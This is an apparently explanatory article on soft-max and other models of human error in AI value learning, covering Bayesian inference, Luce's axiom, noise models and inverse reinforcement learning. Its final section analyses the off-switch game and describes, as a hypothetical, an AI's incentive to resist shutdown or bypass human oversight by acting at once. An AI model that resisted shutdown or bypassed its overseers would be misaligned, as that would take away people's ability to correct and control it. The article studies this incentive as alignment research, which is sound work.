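# Soft-max and other models of imperfect human choice in AI value learning

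## Why does learning values from behaviour need a model of human mistakes?

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do, usually so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers mostly represent what the person wants as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is for that person. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the numbers are called rewards and apply to single steps instead of whole outcomes. An observer can't see either kind of number, only the person's choices. People sometimes choose against their own interests, so any method that infers utility from choices has to assume something about how choices go wrong. The usual assumption is the soft-max rule, under which people make mistakes at random, but the more utility a mistake loses, the less often they make it.

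Programming the utility function by hand would avoid the problem, but people find it very hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can safely pursue. In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed three principles to address this difficulty. An AI's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from these principles.

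### The data, and the missing link

Two common forms of that behaviour are demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the AI watches. Inferring the person's reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Russell introduced it in 1998, though engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s, and developers have since applied it to route planning in Google Maps and to self-driving cars. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two candidate outputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes how developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, alongside demonstrations and automatic checks of whether an answer is right.

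The third form is corrections, in which a person sees a robot doing something wrong and steps in. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people. It treats each correction as a preference for the path the person imposed over the path the robot had planned. The timing of a correction is also informative, since it suggests that the person thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse.

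Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all three forms can be described as a person choosing, roughly in line with their utility, from a set of options. The options are explicit in a comparison, but in a demonstration the AI has to guess the other ways the person could have done the task. Even switching a robot off fits this description, because the person could have let it carry on.

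What connects the choice to the utility is the human model: the assumed probability of each choice, given the person's utility function. (Some papers call it the behavioural model.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows exactly where it enters:

belief in a utility function after the choice ∝ belief before the choice × probability of the choice under that utility function

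The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the total over all candidate utility functions makes the beliefs add up to one. The belief before the choice is the prior. The second factor is the human model, which statisticians call the likelihood. Without it, the AI could not use the choice to update its beliefs. If the AI observes many choices and treats them as independent, it multiplies the prior by one such factor for each choice.

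### Bounded rationality

In the simplest model of human choice, people always pick the option with the highest utility. Economists call this idealised chooser economic man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can solve whatever optimisation problem is needed to find the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon found no evidence that people can carry out such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man with a chooser that has the information and computing capacity of a real organism. Two years later he named this idea bounded rationality.

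Simon's best-known example is a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. To set the ideal acceptance price for each day, the seller would need the probability distribution of offers on all later days. A real seller starts with a high price, adjusts it as offers come in, and takes the first offer that is good enough. Simon later called this satisficing. He also applied the approach to chess positions, where sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and found that a player looking for a good move rather than the best one needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

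Suppose the seller accepts $16,000 in the first week because the offer passes their threshold, even though an offer of $25,000 was likely to arrive by the third week. An observer who assumes the choice was perfect will wrongly conclude that the seller badly needed the money.

People make both random slips and systematic biases when they choose, and the difference matters for value learning because only the slips average out with enough data. A tired person who misjudges a close call might misjudge it the other way next time, whereas a bias recurs in one direction. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. Most judged it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller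 is a bank teller, and asking more people would not remove it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to criticise the standard way of training language models on comparisons, which treats all human error as random noise of one fixed strength.

### One choice, three readings

The values we infer from a person's behaviour depend heavily on our model of how people choose. Suppose Dana is offered a sales job with a signing bonus but no career prospects, and a laboratory job with good prospects but no bonus. Dana takes the sales job, which most people would call the worse of the two.

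An observer is unsure whether Dana is ambitious. The laboratory job's prospects are worth 3 units of utility to her if she is and 0 if she is not, while the bonus is worth 1 either way. The laboratory job is therefore better for her by 2 if she is ambitious and worse by 1 if she is not. Most people in her position are ambitious, so the observer starts out 80% confident that she is.

An observer who assumes Dana is perfectly rational must conclude that Dana is not ambitious, because an ambitious Dana would never have taken the sales job.

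An observer who assumes noisy rationality uses the soft-max rule:

P(option c) = exp(β × U(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U(c′)) over all options c′

Here U is utility, exp is the exponential function and β, the rationality parameter, sets how sharply choices follow utility. With β = 1, an ambitious Dana takes the sales job with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and an unambitious Dana with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Using Bayes' rule, the observer compares 0.8 × 0.12 with 0.2 × 0.73 and is 39% confident that Dana is ambitious.

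The third observer thinks Dana is short-sighted, in that she counts later benefits at a quarter of their true worth to her but otherwise chooses perfectly. An ambitious Dana would then value the prospects at 0.75 and the bonus at 1, so she would take the sales job. An unambitious Dana would take it too, so this observer learns nothing from the choice, and the belief stays at 80%.

| Assumed human model | Chance that an ambitious Dana takes the sales job | Chance that an unambitious Dana takes it | Belief that she is ambitious, after she takes it |
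|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Soft-max, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Soft-max, β = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 73% |
| Short-sighted | 1 | 1 | 80% |

More data of the same kind can make the observer more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose Dana really is ambitious and short-sighted, and she takes the bonus in five such pairs of offers over the years. For the soft-max observer with β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds against ambition by about six, and after the fifth the probability it assigns to her being ambitious is below 0.1%. It would help to observe Dana choosing a year before either job began. The bonus would then lie in the future too, so her short-sightedness would reduce the weight she gives both offers alike, and an ambitious Dana would pick the laboratory.

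Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, simulated a similar case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she may care about a great deal, and she leaves it until the last day. One inference program assumed that she was a soft-max chooser with an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the finished task being worth less to her than the effort of doing it. When she then did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise. A second program allowed for Alice overweighting immediate consequences, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Because Alice was designed to procrastinate, the simulation shows how this error can arise but not how often it would arise with real data.

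### Why better prediction does not settle it

A model can predict Dana's behaviour perfectly and still have her values wrong, because an unambitious, perfectly rational Dana and an ambitious, short-sighted one make the same choice whenever such a pair of offers comes up. Trying several human models and keeping the one that predicts best therefore doesn't guarantee the right values. Nor can anyone check the inferred values against the real ones, because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, those are never directly observed. Wang faced this problem with the robot corrections and had to test the learned values indirectly, by whether they could be used to identify the person's goal and predict when the person would step in.

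The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that working out what a person wants would still be an open problem even if we had a complete table of what they would do in every possible situation and unlimited computing power to study it. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour lets an AI imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI needs a model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to identify which parts of the behaviour to drop.

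Simple models of humans can still be enough in some cases. An AI that only has to match a human expert doesn't need a model of the expert's errors. Christiano also grants that in narrow tasks, such as driving from one point to another, people are close enough to rational for a crude error model to work. He doubts that such a model would work for tasks like designing a city or setting policy, where people make their worst decisions and would benefit most from help.

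Mistakes can also come from missing knowledge. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the AI assumes that the person knew the opening hours, it will infer that they like walking. Soft-max noise does not represent this kind of error well, because the model assumes that people know the exact utility of every option and make mistakes only when choosing between them. For this reason, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) denies that soft-max captures bounded rationality at all.

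### Reading β and τ

In the formula above, β multiplies utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Many papers instead divide utility by a temperature, τ = 1/β, so a high temperature means erratic choices. The term "temperature" comes from physics, as does "Boltzmann rationality", another common name for the soft-max rule.

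Papers are inconsistent in the letters and names they use for this number. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a much-cited model of an AI that decides whether to let a person switch it off, β divides utility, so β = 0 means a perfectly rational human. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), β = 0 means a fully random one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) multiplies value by β and calls it a temperature, while *Showing versus Doing* (2016) divides value by λ and calls it an inverse temperature. It is safest to ignore both the letter and the name and check whether the number multiplies or divides. The β in the off-switch papers divides utility, so it is τ.

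### Two places for a normal distribution

Many of the same papers also assume that one of two quite different things follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve. Two numbers define the curve, the mean (its centre) and the standard deviation σ (its spread). About 68% of values fall within one σ of the mean and about 95% within two.

A normal distribution can represent an AI's belief about utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one for their AI's belief about how good its proposed action would be for the human. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, the action would do some good on average but have a 31% chance of doing harm. Bajgar and colleagues use a normal distribution with many dimensions, one for the long-run value of each action in each situation, and combine it with a soft-max model of human choice. The combination has no exact formula, so they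 approximate it.

Or it can be the noise in human judgement. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suppose that a person perceives each option's utility with a normally distributed error and then picks whichever option seems better. This gives the probit rule:

P(z over y) = Φ((U(z) − U(y)) ÷ (√2 × σ))

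where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With σ = 1, an ambitious Dana would take the sales job about 8% of the time, against 12% under soft-max with β = 1. Wang uses a probit rule for the robot corrections.

A paper can assume that the AI's belief is normally distributed without assuming the same about errors in the person's judgement, and vice versa. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine a normal belief with soft-max choices, whereas Benavoli and colleagues use normal distributions for both. Both standard deviations are usually written as σ, so it helps to check which one a result depends on. The AI has a lot to learn from the person when the σ of its own belief is large, but it learns less from each choice when the σ of the person's judgement is large.

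## What is the soft-max choice rule, and what justifies it?

Since soft-max makes each option's probability proportional to exp(β × its utility), a choice between two options depends only on β and the gap d between their utilities:

P(better option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × d))

If two options differ in value by 1, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3. Widening the gap has the same effect as raising β, so a person with β = 1 also picks the better one 95% of the time when the gap is 3. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

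Dividing one option's probability by another's gives the odds between them, which take a simpler form:

P(a) ÷ P(b) = exp(β × (U(a) − U(b)))

Only the difference in utility appears here, so adding 100 to every option's utility would not change anyone's choices. Neither would doubling every utility and halving β. We can therefore infer from choices only the product of β and utility, not each separately. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that asking for the right temperature is meaningless until someone has fixed the scale of the rewards.

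Many other formulas would also make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Soft-max is popular partly because it is convenient. Train (2012), in *Logit*, calls it by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice between separate options, because its probabilities have an exact formula. But researchers have also derived the rule from more basic assumptions, which imply quite different things about the person choosing.

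### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from two assumptions. The first, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. The second is that every option has some chance of being picked.

Suppose that someone offered an apple and a pear takes the apple twice as often as the pear, and that someone offered a pear and a plum takes the pear three times as often as the plum. Under IIA the same odds hold when all three fruits are on the table. The probabilities must then be in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which makes them 60%, 30% and 10%. Every option gets a single weight in this way, and its probability is its weight divided by the total. Writing v for the natural logarithm of the weight gives

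P(option a) = exp(v(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(v(b)) over all options b

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) state in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* that choices satisfy Luce's two conditions if and only if some function v makes this formula true, and that v is unique up to an additive constant.

This looks like soft-max, but the apple's v of 1.79 is only the logarithm of a frequency, not yet a measure of utility. To interpret it as β times the apple's utility, we have to assume that the logarithm of an option's weight increases linearly with how good the option is for the person.

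### From utility gaps to an exponential

Pitis closes this gap by strengthening IIA. In his version, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, and better options are always more likely. Write ψ(d) for the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c:

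ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all gaps are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. This gives the soft-max rule in terms of utility. The axioms do not determine the value of β.

The argument from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to soft-max needs at least three options. With only two, any rule that makes the choice probability an increasing function of the gap in value satisfies IIA, including the probit rule. People who provide comparisons for training language models usually see only two answers at a time. Soft-max is a natural choice in that setting, but IIA does not imply it.

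Pitis also asks how much it is worth to have a set of options to choose from. With a further axiom, which links an option's probability to the value lost by removing it, he gets

value of the set = (1/β) × ln(the sum of exp(β × U) over all options)

With β = 1, a choice between two options that are each worth 0 is itself worth ln 2, or about 0.69. If someone else picked between them by tossing a coin, the result would be worth 0. Pitis interprets the extra 0.69 as the value of being able to choose, though he acknowledges that his axioms assume this value rather than explain it. An observer can ignore the extra value when making inferences from a single choice, but not from a long task, where the worth of each step includes the worth of the choices it leaves open.

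Luce wanted to describe people, whereas Pitis proposes his axioms as standards for how an artificial agent should choose. If we accept those axioms, his theorem gives us a reason to build agents that use soft-max, but no reason to think Dana chooses her jobs that way.

### Noise on each option

In an older approach, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, normally distributed noise affects a person's impression of each option, and the person picks whichever seems best. This model underlies the probit rule. Economists call any model of this type a random utility model, whatever the noise distribution. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead, the result is exactly the soft-max rule.

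The Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. In its standard form, the noise ε falls below a number c with probability exp(−exp(−c)). Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the choice rule from it. Write v for β × U, and suppose that each option's noise is independent of the others':

1. Hold the noise on option 1 fixed at ε₁. Option 1 seems better than option 2 if ε₂ is less than ε₁ + v₁ − v₂, which has probability exp(−exp(−(ε₁ + v₁ − v₂))).
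2. Average this probability over all values of ε₁, weighting each by how likely it is. The integral has an exact solution, exp(v₁) ÷ (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)).
3. With more options, compare option 1 with the best-looking of the rest. The maximum of several independent Gumbel variables is another Gumbel variable, shifted to ln(exp(v₂) + exp(v₃) + …), so step 2 applies again and gives the soft-max rule for any number of options.

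Measured in units of utility, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β.

Train credits Marley with showing that Gumbel noise produces the formula. In 1974, Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the noise must be Gumbel if choices follow the formula. His proof specifies what the formula assumes about noise, but doesn't make that assumption more plausible. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, saw no clear economic or psychological reason for noise to have this shape. One possible reason, which Pitis mentions, is that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates can produce roughly Gumbel errors, but nobody has yet made this argument exact for sequences of decisions.

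Train treats the noise in the soft-max rule as the part of a person's utility that the researcher doesn't know. For example, a commuter may take the slower bus because they like reading on it, so the choice is right for them but looks random to the economist. In value learning, the noise represents mistakes instead. The formula is the same under both interpretations, and choices alone can't show which is correct. An AI that uses soft-max to correct people's mistakes will therefore also treat any real preference missing from its utility function as a mistake to correct.

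### How soft-max differs from probit

For ordinary choices, Gumbel and normal noise give almost the same probabilities. The table compares soft-max at β = 1 with a probit rule whose noise has standard deviation σ = 1.2 on each option. This σ makes the two curves as similar as possible for small gaps.

| Utility lost by the mistake | Chance of the mistake, soft-max | Chance of the mistake, probit |
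|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 28% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 110 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 500 million |

Telling the curves apart in the top two rows would take very many observations. In the bottom rows, they differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

The choice between soft-max and probit matters to an observer inferring utilities when a person makes a large mistake. Statisticians score a hypothesis by its log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all the choices, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to each one. If a hypothesis implies that a choice was a mistake of size d, that choice lowers its score under soft-max by ln(1 + exp(βd)), which is nearly βd when d is large. Under probit, a large mistake lowers the score by roughly d²/(4σ²), plus a small term that grows slowly. With β = 1 and σ ≈ 1.2, doubling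 the mistake from 10 to 20 raises the soft-max penalty from 10 to 20 and the probit penalty from 20 to 73.

Suppose an observer gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that Maria prefers tea to coffee by 10 units and that she doesn't care which she drinks. If she then takes coffee once, a soft-max observer will favour the first hypothesis again after she has chosen tea 14 times, while a probit observer will need 28. If the supposed preference is 20 units, they will need 28 and 105. A soft-max observer therefore recovers faster when people occasionally do something very foolish. Even this recovery may be too slow if Maria pressed the wrong button on the machine, because the chance of that has little to do with how much she likes tea.

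### The cost of precision

Soft-max also emerges from a trade-off that involves no noise distribution at all. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the options:

H = −(the sum of p × ln p over all options)

Entropy, H, is 0 when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The soft-max rule gives the probabilities that maximise expected utility plus H/β. For example, with two options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, always choosing the better one scores 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. Choosing the better one 73% of the time scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, which is the maximum. In general, at the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot raise the score, so U − (ln p + 1)/β must be the same for every option. Solving for p gives the soft-max rule.

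Researchers have understood this trade-off in two ways. The first, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, concerns what an observer should assume. An observer who knows only a person's average utility, and wants to assume as little else as possible, should adopt the most even distribution with that average. That distribution is soft-max, and the average determines β. This is a principle for reasoning under ignorance, and it would be just as valid if people in fact chose quite differently.

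On the other reading it concerns the chooser, for whom precision is expensive. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, suppose that a person starts with habitual choice probabilities and pays a cost for moving away from them. Here β measures the resources available for thinking, such as time. The best compromise is to choose each option with probability proportional to

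habitual probability × exp(β × utility)

which reduces to soft-max if the person has no habits that favour one option over another.

To test this, Ortega and Stocker had 30 people solve visual puzzles in 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. β and the scale of utility can't be measured separately, so they arbitrarily set β to 1 for a time limit of one second. The fitted β rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled. This supports the idea that β reflects how much thinking a person can do, and implies that a value of β measured at one speed won't hold at another. People in a hurry tended towards their habitual answers rather than guessing evenly among all eight, so the formula with habits fitted better than plain soft-max.

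Such a cost may have a biological basis. Glimcher argues in *Efficiently irrational* that the brain uses energy to represent values precisely, and that evolution has balanced this energy use against the benefit of choosing consistently. That would explain why people's choices are somewhat noisy, but it would not show that the cost takes the form of entropy, which is the assumption that produces an exponential.

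### Choosing what to find out

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* objects that people often don't know what their options are worth. The derivations so far don't address this objection, but Matějka and McKay's 2015 derivation partly does.

Their chooser starts with beliefs about what each option might pay and can investigate before deciding. A manager interviewing candidates, for instance, decides how long to talk to each of them and what to ask. Information has a price: λ for each unit by which it reduces the chooser's uncertainty, measured as entropy. This is roughly like paying a fixed fee for every yes-or-no question. The chooser buys the most useful information, stops when more would cost more than it is worth, and takes the option that then looks best. Economists call this rational inattention. Matějka and McKay prove that the resulting choice probabilities are

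P(option i) = wᵢ × exp(vᵢ/λ) ÷ the sum of wⱼ × exp(vⱼ/λ) over all options j

where vᵢ is what option i really pays and wᵢ is the overall probability of choosing it, before the chooser has learned anything. If the options all look alike at the start, the weights are equal and cancel out. What remains is soft-max with β = 1/λ, so the temperature τ is the price of information. Raising the stakes tenfold has the same effect as making information ten times cheaper, because people investigate more when more depends on the answer.

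The weights matter a great deal when the options don't look alike. Suppose a well-known brand has a weight of 0.9 and an unknown brand has a weight of 0.1, with λ = 1, and the unknown brand is better for the shopper by 1. The shopper will choose the unknown brand only 23% of the time. An observer who assumes plain soft-max with β = 1 will wrongly conclude that the well-known brand is better for the shopper by 1.2, and seeing more purchases will make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

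Rational inattention can also produce patterns that are impossible in any random utility model, such as an option becoming more popular when another is added. Suppose a savings account always pays 0.5, while a fund pays 1 in rare conditions and 0 otherwise. If those conditions are rare enough, an investor will take the account without checking whether they hold. Now add an investment that gains a large sum in normal conditions and loses as much in the rare ones. It is now worthwhile to find out which conditions hold, and an investor who learns that they are the rare ones will buy the fund.

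This is probably the most convincing derivation as an account of human error, because it explains where the mistakes come from. It still assumes a lot about the chooser, who has to work out the best possible plan of investigation. Matějka and McKay also acknowledge that their results depend crucially on measuring the cost of information by entropy. The person from the previous section who walks to a closed café fits the model only if they knew they might be wrong about the opening hours and judged that checking wasn't worth the effort.

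Pitis takes the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the soft-max form is important. But the derivations are less independent than their number suggests. Luce's argument, the Gumbel noise derivation and Pitis's own theorem have IIA, or something close to it, in common, and both cost-based arguments build in entropy. None of the derivations starts from data on how people err.

### The red bus and the blue bus

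The economist Gérard Debreu criticised IIA in 1960, and his objection is best known in a version with buses. A commuter likes the car and the bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue, but the commuter doesn't care about colour. IIA requires the odds between the car and each colour of bus to remain even, so each of the three options now has a probability of one third. Common sense suggests that the car should stay at 50%, with 25% for each colour of bus.

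The same error can distort values inferred from choices. Suppose the commuter chooses the car 50% of the time and each bus 25% of the time. An observer who assumes soft-max with β = 1 and counts the buses as separate options will infer that the commuter values the car more than either bus by ln 2, or about 0.69, although the commuter is indifferent.

Pitis gives the example of a language model with 11 candidate answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of each other, and one has a different meaning. Soft-max gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other answer 9%.

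Switching from Gumbel to normal noise doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the three options are equally good and have independent noise with the same distribution, each has a one-third chance of seeming best, whatever that distribution is. The problem is the assumption of independence, because someone who overrates the red bus this morning will overrate the blue one too. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic" for many choices and proposed a probit model in which the noise on similar options is correlated. But Heckman notes that this model's probabilities become hard to compute when there are many options.

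Another fix, the nested logit model, keeps the exponentials but sorts similar options into groups. A number between 0 and 1 indicates how strongly the noise is correlated within a group. For the commuter, the car's probability is 33% when this number is 0, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to 50% when it is almost 1. The rational inattention model doesn't need this fix, because a person who knows beforehand that two options have the same payoff will treat them as one.

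Pitis concludes that IIA is appropriate when the options are genuinely distinct, and that it then lets designers add or remove options without readjusting the odds between the rest. He recommends grouping options that resemble each other. He also suggests a simple test: take two options and check whether the odds between them change when others are added or removed. The test is easy to apply to fruit on a table but harder for a robot watching a person reach for a cup, because an arm can move in countless slightly different ways and somebody has to decide which of them count as the same.

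### What mistakes reveal

If Maria always picks what is best for her, watching her choose between tea, coffee and water will reveal only her ranking of the three. She would make the same choices whether she preferred tea to coffee slightly or strongly. An AI often needs to know how strong the preference is, for example when deciding whether good tea is worth a long detour.

Mistakes show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, as long as they become rarer when more is at stake. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of four QR codes, each a grid of 441 black and white squares. A person picks one code and receives one euro for every black square in it. The codes have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, but these are so hard to count that three research assistants given ten minutes produced three different sets of totals. A person with no time picks whichever code catches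 their eye, which reveals nothing about their preferences. A person with unlimited time always picks the code with 248, which shows that they prefer more money to less but not by how much. A person with a few seconds will confuse 242 with 248 more often than 229 with 248, and how often they confuse two codes shows how far apart the codes are in value.

Under soft-max one can read the gap directly from the odds:

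U(a) − U(b) = (1/β) × ln(P(a) ÷ P(b))

If Maria picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and tea over water 95% of the time, then under soft-max her preference for tea over water is about three times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee, whatever β is. Gaps also add up, so an observer can measure a strong preference by summing the smaller gaps between intermediate options. Measuring a large gap directly is impractical because mistakes are so rare. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, an observer would see about one mistake in 22,000 choices.

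The accuracy of these measurements depends on the assumed curve. A probit observer who saw the same 73% and 95% would put the ratio at 2.7 instead of 3, a small difference. But if Maria picks tea over dishwater in all but one of 22,000 choices, the soft-max observer will conclude that this preference is 10 times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee, and the probit observer that it is 6.4 times as strong. And if she makes mistakes equally often whether the stakes are high or low, their frequency doesn't indicate how strong her preferences are.

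### How the rule entered AI

Bradley and Terry had already used the two-option form of the rule in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, and developers now use the same form to train language models. Economists later extended soft-max to sequences of decisions. In 1987, John Rust added Gumbel noise to a model of long-term planning to study when Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager, replaced bus engines. Pitis notes that this produced the main equation of what is now called soft or entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, decades before researchers in that field adopted it.

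The soft-max rule lets inverse reinforcement learning handle demonstrators who make mistakes. Early methods looked for a reward function under which the demonstrations were optimal. Many reward functions pass this test, including one that gives zero reward everywhere, but a single mistake by the demonstrator could rule out every useful one. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each observed action a probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. A mistake then counts as evidence against a reward function without ruling it out.

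A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and applied it to taxi drivers' routes. They chose the probability distribution over whole routes that matched the drivers' average behaviour, such as how much they used motorways, and was otherwise as even as possible. As explained above, this makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when the outcome of each turn is certain.

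Soft-max can give different probabilities when applied to single actions than when applied to whole routes. Suppose a driver can take the motorway or a back road, the back road later forks into two lanes, and all three routes are equally good. Soft-max over single actions gives the motorway a probability of 50% and each lane 25%, while soft-max over whole routes gives each route one third. Ziebart and colleagues wanted the even split because they held that equally rewarding routes should be equally likely.

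By 2020 the rule was familiar enough that Jeon, Milli and Dragan could build a unified account of human feedback on it. In their approach, the designer must specify which robot behaviour each of the person's options stands for, and often the options themselves. For example, a person who pushes a robot's arm aside could have pushed it in other ways, and what the robot learns from the push depends on which of those alternatives the designer included among the options.

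## What do soft-max choices and normal beliefs imply about an AI that can be switched off?

In the off-switch game, a person chooses whether to let an AI carry on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the game to find out when an AI designed to serve a person would leave that person able to switch it off. The answer depends on how unsure the AI is about what the person wants and how often the person makes mistakes. They worked this out for an AI whose belief is normally distributed and a person who follows the soft-max rule.

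Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". So, contrary to what some people have argued since Turing's talk, a machine can have a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an AI's utility function so that it would accept being switched off and otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the AI can benefit from leaving the switch alone.

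### The game

An AI is considering an action that would give the human utility U. The AI doesn't know U, but it has a belief about it in the form of a probability distribution. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0.

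All the payoffs are the human's, because the AI's only objective is the human's utility. The game lets the AI decide whether the human can switch it off. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained that he and his co-authors wanted to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, so they had to include an option that avoids oversight. That option is acting at once, which stands for anything that keeps the human from using the switch.

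Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E for an average over the AI's belief. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)U] and acting is worth E[U], so the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the AI should defer. If it is negative, the AI should act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when E[U] is negative.

The value of acting depends only on the mean of the AI's belief. Researchers in reinforcement learning often ignore uncertainty about rewards because a system that can never learn more about its reward behaves the same if they replace the distribution with its mean. The value of deferring depends on more than the mean because the human's response depends on U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, operated the switch, π would be a constant p and deferring would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the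 better of the other two options.

### A human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI facing such a human never loses by deferring, and that it strictly gains if it believes U could be either positive or negative.

Deferring to this human yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. For every possible U, that is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so it is at least as good on average. Deferring is better than acting when U is negative and better than switching off when U is positive, so if U could have either sign, deferring beats both alternatives on average. This proof works for a belief of any shape, normal or not.

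Russell illustrates the theorem with an example that Neth (2025) examines in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes its utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice avoids a 40% chance of a hotel that would be worth −20 to her on average.

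Rob should ask even when very confident. With a belief spread evenly from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking has shrunk to 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about the value of information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before deciding. In the off-switch game, the AI learns from the human's response whether U is positive or negative.

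Neth points out that Good's result requires the learner to maximise expected utility and be certain of updating by Bayes' rule. A real AI might instead give extra weight to the worst case, or might expect to update imperfectly because exact Bayesian updating can take an impractical amount of computation. Such an AI could sometimes prefer not to learn. This objection is strongest when the AI hears the human's answer and then decides for itself. If the human never errs and the answer takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as not deferring, whatever U turns out to be, so even a very cautious AI has no reason to avoid it.

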